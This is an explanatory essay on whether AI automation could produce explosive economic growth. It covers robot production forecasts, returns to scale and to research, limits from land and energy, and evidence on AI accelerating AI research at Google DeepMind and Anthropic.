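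Few of these robots do industrial work. Wang (2026) estimates in *Humanoid robot production surges* that only about 10 percent of those made in 2025 went into real-world use. IDC puts the share at 16 percent for 2025 and about 30 percent for the first half of 2026. Yang (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* that Counterpoint attributes 13 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total.

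The humanoid robots that companies have put to work mostly repeat one task in a controlled area. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution center. At another customer's factories, it moved about 25,000 bins with roughly 98 percent accuracy. Agility's trial program for Digit costs companies about $500,000. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina before Figure retired them.

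Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in regular production in factories and supply chains through 2028. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 by 2030, and by October IDC was forecasting annual shipments of more than 750,000 for that year. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in October that the company would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate is about a million a year, twice what the world's current supply of reducers would allow.

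Shipments are also a poor measure of what robots can do. Windows on Theory reports being unaware of any data for robots comparable to METR's measurements for software tasks. Forecasters therefore have a doubling time for the number of robots but none for their abilities, and the economic effect depends on both.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas argued that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has backed a related claim with a bet. They accept that AI's abilities will keep improving very quickly, and that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they think such growth would need five assumptions to hold together:

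1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

These five conditions are related, so the outcome is less improbable than the length of the list suggests. AI that could automate research would probably speed up other automation too. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since Binder gets annual doubling of physical output with no new technology.

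The first assumption is demanding if growth must stay in double digits. At 10 percent a year for 15 years, output rises 4.2-fold. In the one-input economy with σ at 0.5, that requires machines to make half of all tasks free, or three-quarters of them ten times cheaper. Three-quarters is more than all American cognitive work, so robots would have to do some physical work too. Ordinary productivity growth and extra capital would lower the requirement somewhat. Windows on Theory notes that the share of automated tasks has risen slowly and steadily for 80 years, which favors Moll and Imas.

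A single year of growth above 10 percent is much easier to reach than a long boom. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4 percent without any rapid progress in robotics. Moll and Imas's claim covers both a short burst and a long boom, but it is more secure for the long boom.

Robots could take over much of the world's physical work by the late 2030s only if production kept doubling quickly. Suppose factories make 10 million capable humanoids in 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a surge in demand. A robot that works nonstop at human speed does the work of about 4.4 people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

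| Doubling time after 2030 | Humanoids built, 2030–2035 | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 630 million | 2.8 billion |
| 2 years | 170 million | 740 million |
| 3 years | 115 million | 500 million |
| 8 years (as for robotic arms) | 75 million | 330 million |

The 10 million robots from 2030 would replace only about 44 million of the billions of people who do physical work. Leaving out robots is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make a model far wrong about 2030. By 2035 the effect of the omission could be minor or enormous, depending on a doubling time that nobody can yet observe.

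The second assumption concerns what people buy. If half of all tasks become ten times cheaper and σ is 0.5, those tasks' share of spending falls from 50 to 24 percent, and further improvements in them add half as much to growth as before. Moll and Imas say the money could instead go to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them.

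Suppose households spend 20 percent of their budgets on manufactured goods and the rest on services that only people can provide, again with σ at 0.5. If the supply of goods doubles every year and the supply of services stays the same, total consumption grows by 11 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second and 3 percent in the third. The total increase can never exceed 25 percent. Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but he forecasts physical output instead of GDP, so his forecast and the claims of Moll and Imas could both be true of the same economy.

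But GDP also includes investment, and investors might keep buying machines after consumers had enough goods. When Binder's economy reinvests half its output, production grows by about 52 percent a year. As long as half of all spending went to machines and their supply grew that fast, machines would add more than 20 percentage points to GDP growth even if nothing else grew. Binder expects companies and countries to invest at least that much to keep up with one another. The second assumption thus depends largely on the third, and on whether investors would keep expanding industry when consumers mostly wanted something else.

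### If AI speeds up the robot makers

The best reply to Moll and Imas is that AI might shorten the delays that slow physical automation. Denain and Rivière assume in their timelines that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, but they expect robots that build robots to shorten those timelines, at least after the first few waves of production.

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote work already includes mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Hardware is less of an obstacle because machines can already do skilled physical work under competent control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If this is right, capable robots could follow soon after capable software, and the slow progress of robotics before 2026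 would be a poor guide to later progress.

AI would probably save less time on construction. The fastest builders already finish large factories in about six months, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut that to between three and six months. Equipment still has to cool, cutting tools wear out, and some specialized machines take more than a year to arrive. AI could therefore start rapid robot production many years sooner, but shorten each later doubling by only a few months.

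The disagreement then depends mostly on when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder says nobody knows whether this will happen in 2030 or 2050. Even the slow start he expects would be fast by historical standards, because an economy that doubles in seven years grows by 10.4 percent a year. If such AI arrives in 2030 and investors respond as he expects, physical output could be growing at double-digit rates well before 2041, when Moll and Imas's 15 years end. If it arrives in 2050, they could be right about the next 15 years and Binder about what follows.

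## Returns to scale when machines replace labor

Binder's automated economy keeps doubling at a steady pace because it has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many robots, factories and power plants produce twice as much. With decreasing returns, doubling the inputs less than doubles output, and growth that depends on reinvestment slows. With increasing returns, output more than doubles and growth accelerates.

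Ideas are the main reason to expect increasing returns. In an example from Davidson, a second factory needs its own workers and machines but can use the same solar panel design as the first. Copying every factory and worker therefore doubles output without any new ideas. If productivity-raising ideas also double, each factory produces twice as much and total output quadruples.

Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to increases in enough of the inputs to production. For about 150 years, it has led to more machines and research, but not more workers. AI could change that. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but which its owners can accumulate like any other capital.

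### The condition for accelerating growth

Suppose output is

Y = A × K^(1−β) × X^β

K now covers everything the economy can build, including robots and the computers that run AI. X is whatever the economy can't build more of, such as land, and β (beta) is the share of income that X earns in a competitive market. The economy spends one fixed share of output on new machines and another on research. The returns to research, γ (gamma), are the long-run percentage rise in the stock of ideas for each 1 percent rise in research.

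If output grows at a steady rate g, then machines and research also grow at g, and ideas grow at γ × g. Adding up their contributions gives the growth of output:

γ × g + (1 − β) × g

This equals g only if γ equals β. If γ is larger, the inputs add more growth than it took to produce them, so growth accelerates. If γ is smaller, growth fades.

The next table shows what happens when the economy doubles both its machines and its research budget, with γ at 0.32.

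| Share of fixed inputs, β | Output with twice the machines | Output once ideas catch up | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00× | 2.50× | accelerates |
| 0.10 | 1.87× | 2.33× | accelerates |
| 0.30 | 1.62× | 2.03× | barely accelerates |
| 0.35 | 1.57× | 1.96× | fades |
| 0.67 | 1.26× | 1.58× | fades |

The last row resembles today's economy, where people are the main input that investment cannot increase. Growth continues there only because the workforce grows. If X grows by 1 percent a year, growth in the same equations settles at β/(β−γ) percent, or about 1.9 percent, a year. Full automation moves labor from X to K, which could reduce β from about two-thirds to the share of land and other natural resources.

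When β is zero, any positive γ is enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with data in place of ideas. As data and capital accumulate, machines take over more tasks, and output becomes infinite in finite time despite diminishing returns to data.

If X does not grow, steady exponential growth requires γ and β to be exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Davidson found that most models of long-run growth need a similar coincidence, and became more inclined to see the steady growth since 1900 as a temporary phase.

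### How economists estimate the returns to research

The value of 0.32 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of American productivity with the growth of research. To measure research, the paper divides spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

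In a 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues found that this number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per researcher had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year. Dividing 5.1 by 1.5 gives 3.4, a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and γ is its reciprocal, 0.29. The published paper's figure is 3.1, which gives a γ of 0.32.

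The revision is small, but it changes the result for a fixed share of 0.30 from fading to accelerating growth. Another calculation from the draft's data divides 1.5 by the 4.3 percent annual growth in research, which moves γ the other way, to 0.35. The two methods would agree if TFP growth had been constant, but it fell by almost half over the period.

Estimates for particular industries differ far more.

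| Where the 2017 draft measures ideas | How quickly they get harder to find | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Listed companies | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Density of computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |

The value for chips reflects the fact that each improvement in density made the next one only slightly harder. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but density grew by 35 percent a year during that time. The company figures are the least reliable, because they are based on growth in sales, stock market value or employment as a stand-in for new ideas, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank.

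The economy-wide estimate of γ could be too high or too low. TFP also rises when workers move to better firms, which has nothing to do with research, and American firms use foreign discoveries, but the estimate counts only American research. But Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. In that case, useful research has grown more slowly than research spending, and γ is higher than estimated. All of this evidence comes from human researchers, and millions of copies of one AI system might duplicate each other's work more than people do, or coordinate much better.

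### What happens when land or energy becomes scarce

Economists have even less evidence about β in an automated economy. Erdil and Besiroglu state the same condition in terms of the inputs that an economy can accumulate. They calculate that growth accelerates if those inputs have returns to scale above 0.68. Estimates for labor and capital today are well above 0.68, which suggests that β could be well below 0.32 after full automation. But those estimates come from economies that have plenty of land and energy relative to their machines.

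The formula above keeps β constant because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between X and everything else. If the elasticity is lower, the fixed inputs earn a growing share of income as they become scarce. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the fixed inputs start with 5 percent of income, their share passes 32 percent when the stock of machines has risen about ninefold. That takes 16 years if machines accumulate at 15 percent a year and eight years at 30 percent. An economy could therefore begin with strongly increasing returns and lose them within a decade or two.

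Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that land and energy would stop growth this soon. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold without using land or energy more efficiently. They estimate that this leaves enough room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages only 26 percent a year, so the transition would have to be slightly shorter.

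A bigger problem with using these limits to estimate returns to scale is that they show where growth would have to stop, while β depends on how expensive land and energy become along the way. In the example above, increasing returns disappear after a ninefold expansion, far short of a hundredfold. New technology could delay this by producing more from each acre or watt, and investors could open new mines or build solar farms in deserts. How much these would help is an open question.

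### When research sectors help one another

The single equation also leaves out an effect that makes acceleration more likely. Some research improves chips and AI software, which makes machine researchers cheaper, and those researchers can then improve chips and software further. In the equation, a given amount of output always buys the same number of machine researchers.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarizes a 2026 model of these connections that they built with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. In the model, growth accelerates if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In the basic version, this depends only on labor's current share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

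A simplified calculation shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the number of AI workers, adjusted for quality, rises by 1 percent. Research effort then rises by f percent everywhere. With a γ of 5 for chips, hardware improves by 5f percent. If software has a γ of 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, it improves by f percent. Output rises by about 1.5f percent, which consists of f percent from the extra work and about half as much from better technology, once ordinary capital has caught up. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, it buys 1.5f percent more of them. Altogether, the effective number of AI workers rises by

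5f + f + 1.5f = 7.5f percent

This is more than the original 1 percent if f is above about 13 percent.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate their model using estimates from Bloom and colleagues and from research on AI algorithms. The threshold is again 13 percent when AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. A task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward the threshold as a task in ordinary production, compared with five times in the simplified version. In one illustrative calculation, AI does all software research and a small fraction of other work, and output becomes infinite within six years.

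By comparison, in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030, AI automates about 9 percent of all work in the substantial scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one. The threshold falls between these two figures. Korinek also led the work on the scenarios, but their model leaves out the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, so its results would not show the economy crossing the threshold.

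However, the 13 percent figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out weak links. With a lower elasticity, growth slows as human tasks become the bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and show that growth can still accelerate, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. The condition then depends on the future speed of automation as well as its current extent, which makes it much harder to check. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to show dramatic growth.

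### The historical case for increasing returns

Davidson's 2021 report bases the argument on the history of growth, which sped up until about 1880 as higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. AI that could replace workers would restore this loop, with machines taking the place of the additional people.

Davidson cites a study of five regions that had been isolated from one another since the end of the last ice age. Their technological ranking in 1500 matched the ranking of their initial populations exactly, as expected if more people produce more ideas. But five regions are a small sample, and other evidence fits the theory less well. David Roodman fitted a model with this feedback to world output since 10,000 BCE, and growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model could explain. Growth may have jumped once, for reasons specific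 to that period, instead of accelerating smoothly for millennia.

Roodman's model has a median forecast of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson does not trust this date because the model assumes that population still rises with output. Davidson would take such models seriously only if AI could replace human workers. In that case, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth above one-third and the probability that some bottleneck would prevent it below one-half.

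Erdil and Besiroglu add an argument that doesn't depend on increasing returns. If companies can build digital workers cheaply enough, output can grow by 30 percent a year without new technology. In their model, this requires investing a fifth of output when the computing hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000. They base that cost on a middle estimate of how much computation the human brain does. With an estimate ten times higher, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6 percent. These figures leave out robots and the wear and tear on equipment. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of output to grow by 30 percent. Falling chip prices would reduce the investment needed.

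Growth in this second argument is explosive but does not accelerate. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a decade of very fast growth even if they were wrong about γ and β.

### Regulation and incomplete automation

Governments could keep β high by requiring people to do certain jobs, or by restricting the training of AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay growth rather than prevent it, because countries that adopted AI would gain so much wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, and cite Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers defeated the ban. But Britain was eager to use the machines at home and only wanted to keep them from other countries, so its failure is weak evidence about whether governments could restrain a technology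 they all considered dangerous.

Incomplete automation could also prevent explosive growth. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution were one-third, output could rise at most eightfold, which would allow only eight years of 30 percent annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this combination might block explosive growth but consider both numbers pessimistic.

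Automation could also be complete but slow. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. They think the transition would take 40 years at most. They also point out that even steady automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth at the end, when the last weak links disappear. But this assumes that machines can eventually do those last tasks.

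Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and give each of five, including regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation, a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth. If those five were independent and each had a 20 percent chance, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one prevented it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related, since AI good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably help with the others. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

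### How long it would take to find out

The equation for β and γ produces the same kinds of path as the earlier example, with ε = (γ−β)/(1+γ−β). In the following paths, γ is 0.32, machines do not wear out, and growth starts at 10 percent a year after full automation.

| β | Growth after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12.2% | 22% | 111% | 77× |
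| 0.30 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.2% | 22× |
| 0.35 | 9.7% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 18× |

Output becomes infinite in year 55 if β is 0.10, after about 450 years if β is 0.30, and never if β is 0.35. A change of 0.05 in β, or a similar change in γ, can therefore determine whether growth accelerates or fades. Yet after 30 years, the economy with a β of 0.30 is only about 25 percent larger than the one with a β of 0.35. The difference between 0.10 and 0.30 affects a 30-year forecast far more, although growth accelerates in both cases.

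Forecasters would need a long time to tell these paths apart, because annual growth also varies for other reasons. Suppose these fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, as in the postwar United States, and are independent from year to year. The table shows roughly how long the difference in average growth would take to reach twice its standard error, even if forecasters knew the starting growth rate exactly.

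| Values of β to tell apart | Growth starts at 2% | Growth starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.35 | 95 years | 12 years |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 285 years | 33 years |

Forecasters can't start collecting this evidence yet, because people still do most of the work and β consists mostly of labor's share. Meanwhile, they can improve their estimates of γ and watch whether land and energy take a larger share of income as automation spreads. But if β turned out to be close to γ, the economy would be more than 20 times larger before forecasters could tell from growth data alone whether growth was accelerating or fading.

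## Returns to intelligence

AI may increase one input, thinking, much faster than factories or power plants can grow. The returns to intelligence are the extra output or discovery that more or better thinking produces when the other inputs stay fixed.

Returns to intelligence can be low even in an economy with constant returns to scale. In the restaurant example, with an elasticity of substitution of one-half between cooking and serving, doubling both doubles output, while doubling only the cooking raises it by a third.

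Forecasters need to know how much extra thinking improves AI itself, how much it speeds up other research, and how much it raises the output of ordinary businesses. These effects may differ a lot, because a software researcher needs little besides computers, while a drug researcher needs patients and a haulage company needs trucks.

### Whether AI software can keep improving itself

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an introduction from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reduces the case of AI research to whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality when the number of chips stays the same. If it does, each doubling of the AI researchers produces the next, because software that is twice as good can run twice as many of them on the same chips.

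The test is whether γ, the returns to research from the previous section, is at least one for AI software. This threshold is higher than for the whole economy because only the software feeds back into research here. The following table assumes that AI does all the research, the researchers never duplicate one another's work, and the first doubling takes six months.

| γ for AI software | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
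|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2 years | 11 years | 37 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Past algorithmic research does not show which row is right. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimates suggest that the value could be below one but has a good chance of being above it.

Any such feedback must also weaken as the software approaches its limits. Davidson took both effects into account in March 2025 and estimated that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, with ten years in one also possible. Software efficiency has recently more than tripled each year. At that rate, three years of progress would multiply the number of digital workers by 27, from 10 million to 270 million, and ten years would multiply it by about 59,000.

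### The time each round of improvement takes

Economists usually write this feedback as

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−d)

where A is the efficiency of the software and k sets the starting speed. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers, after allowing for duplicated work, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than d, which is the doubling test again, since γ equals λ/d. The equation then gives infinite efficiency at a finite date.

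Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, because a new model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so a finite-time singularity is impossible however large the improvements are. A singularity requires the generation time to fall toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit.

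Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. If every doubling must take at least a month, this removes the singularity without making progress slow. Computers are only 64 times as fast after four years, but from then on their speed doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

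Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a high but steady rate once that time stopped falling, and level off near some limit. A model fitted to the accelerating phase would fail in the next one.

Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the equation, early measurements of returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on how returns behave at levels of ability that no system has reached. Returns above one are still some evidence for an explosion. Ord suggests that regulators require AI companies to report their generation times.

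### What has happened inside the AI companies

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

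A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is a poor measure of progress. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on a measured trend, though it may already have been out of date by the end of November.

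The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

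METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

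The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If researchers and computing power contributed equally, with an elasticity of one between them, researchers would have to become 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold.

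The result surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Not long before, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they had pushed back their forecast for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because they had come to expect less help from AI before that point. After METR's report, all of them expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed its development. A growth model that used the August forecast as an input would have been out of date by November.

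Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has probably crossed it, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

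A doubled pace of research does not show whether the speedup compounds, which is what the doubling test is meant to determine. AI could double the speed of research once, by taking over most of the coding, even if γ for software were well below one. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising after AI had taken over the work, without help from additional chips. METR did not see any obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also did not see any strong diminishing returns so far. These observations are much more informative about 2027 than about 2030.

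The two companies' results are also hard to compare because each has its own index of capabilities, and the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### How much AI can speed up other research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents a model that applies to any field, from cancer drugs to software. (Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, is not the Jones who wrote the essay on AI and the economic future.) In the model, a laboratory with a fixed budget has to complete many tasks, and its progress is an average of how much of each task it gets done. That progress depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold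 back the rest.

The strength of these bottlenecks is a matter of which kind of average applies. Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the smallest values and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one-half. If AI is infinitely good at its tasks, the maximum speed-up is then

1 / (labor's share of research spending × share of human tasks that people still do)²

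Labor receives about two-thirds of research spending in the United States. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now, humans would still do three-quarters of them. Two-thirds times three-quarters is one-half, and one divided by the square of one-half is 4, so even infinitely capable AI would make this research only four times as fast.

The next table extends the example to less capable AI. It uses Jones's full formula and his assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks.

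| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10× as productive | 100× as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.25× |
| 25% | 1.2× | 2.5× | 3.4× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.4× | 4.1× | 6.8× | 9× |
| 90% | 2.0× | 14× | 59× | 225× |

As with the weak-link ceiling on output, taking over more tasks matters more than getting better at the same ones. Once AI does a quarter of the human tasks, increasing its improvement from a hundredfold to infinite adds little, but extending the hundredfold improvement to 90 percent of the tasks raises the speed-up from 3.4-fold to 59-fold.

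The limits in the table may be too high, because they are based on every research machine improving, including microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI performs only half of the work that machines do now, and takes over no human tasks, the limit in the first row falls from 2.25 to 1.44. Even that speed-up would matter eventually. Jones notes that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times as rich.

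The case for strong bottlenecks rests partly on an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how the contributions of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that the harmonic mean was roughly right for the median field. The study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

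Bottlenecks should be weakest in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and strongest in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. The slower fields may then hold back growth across the economy, even if other fields advance quickly.

Jones's figures also describe only the initial speed-up. Suppose AI suddenly makes all research ten times as productive in an economy where TFP was growing by 1 percent a year. With γ at 0.32, TFP growth jumps to 10 percent, then falls to about 4 percent after five years and 3 percent after ten, because each discovery makes the next one harder. The stock of ideas ends up about twice as large as it would have been. Research could keep growing quickly only if AI kept getting better or the economy kept spending more on it. In Korinek and colleagues' model for 2030, AI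 affects research only by enlarging the budget, so the model also leaves out the initial jump.

### When more thinking stops raising output

Most work is not research. For ordinary production, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper published by the Brookings Institution, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector does whatever requires a body or a machine in a particular place, including surgery and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector does everything that people could do remotely. Output depends on both:

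Y = [τ × P^(−2/3) + (1−τ) × I^(−2/3)]^(−3/2)

P is physical work, I is intelligence work, and τ is the weight on physical work. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of 0.6. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the physical and intelligence sectors, so Kording and Marinescu take this value from estimates for labor and capital in American manufacturing.

If P stays fixed while I grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With both inputs starting at 1 and an illustrative τ of one-half, the ceiling is 2.83.

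| Intelligence work | Output |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 |
| 2× | 1.36 |
| 10× | 2.11 |
| 100× | 2.64 |
| Infinite | 2.83 |

A hundredfold increase therefore delivers about 90 percent of the gains that intelligence alone can ever bring. That increase would take a little over three years if intelligence work doubled every six months, and 13 years if it doubled every two years. In the faster case, growth would be very fast at first and then nearly stop, even though AI kept improving at the same rate.

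Kording and Marinescu hold physical inputs fixed because AI improves much faster. They note that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. Holding physical inputs fixed is reasonable for a forecast of a few years. Over longer periods, the ceiling on output rises in proportion to physical work, so robots that could build more robots would keep raising it.

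Their evidence that intelligence saturates is suggestive but limited. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises.

Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak, in the 1990s and 2000s. American workers surveyed in late 2024 reported that AI saved them time equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. But earnings data cover only the range of human ability, and the survey was about chatbots far weaker than the AI systems of 2026.

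The model also keeps the physical sector's technology fixed, so its AI can use trucks and machine tools more efficiently but cannot invent better ones. Such inventions would raise the ceiling, so the returns in ordinary production depend partly on the returns in research. The ceiling disappears if the elasticity is above one, as it could be if video calls and software replace many services that people now provide in person.

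### Minds unlike human researchers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped popularize the idea of "marginal returns to intelligence" in an October 2024 essay. He proposes asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", a passage Jones quotes. Like the economists, Amodei thinks intelligence has complements, and he asks which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would contain millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, such a country would not make research ten times as fast if more than half of human research tasks required work outside a computer and bottlenecks were as strong as the harmonic mean implies.

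The evidence on bottlenecks, like the estimates of γ, comes from human researchers, who may be a poor guide to how AI would do research. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people working on frontier AI, while existing data centers could run the equivalent of millions of engineers if AI reached the level of a human engineer. An AI that thought 60 times as fast as a person would do an hour's thinking in a minute, and its copies could share whatever one of them learned. Human scientists have to specialize more as knowledge accumulates, and Jones acknowledges that AI's ability to combine knowledge from many fields could be an essential advantage.

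Making researchers more intelligent may also have different effects from adding more of them. The usual equation for AI software includes only the number of researchers that a given set of chips can run. Ord calls it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Data on past research provide little evidence about the effect of greater intelligence, since the number of scientists has risen enormously while their natural ability has presumably changed little.

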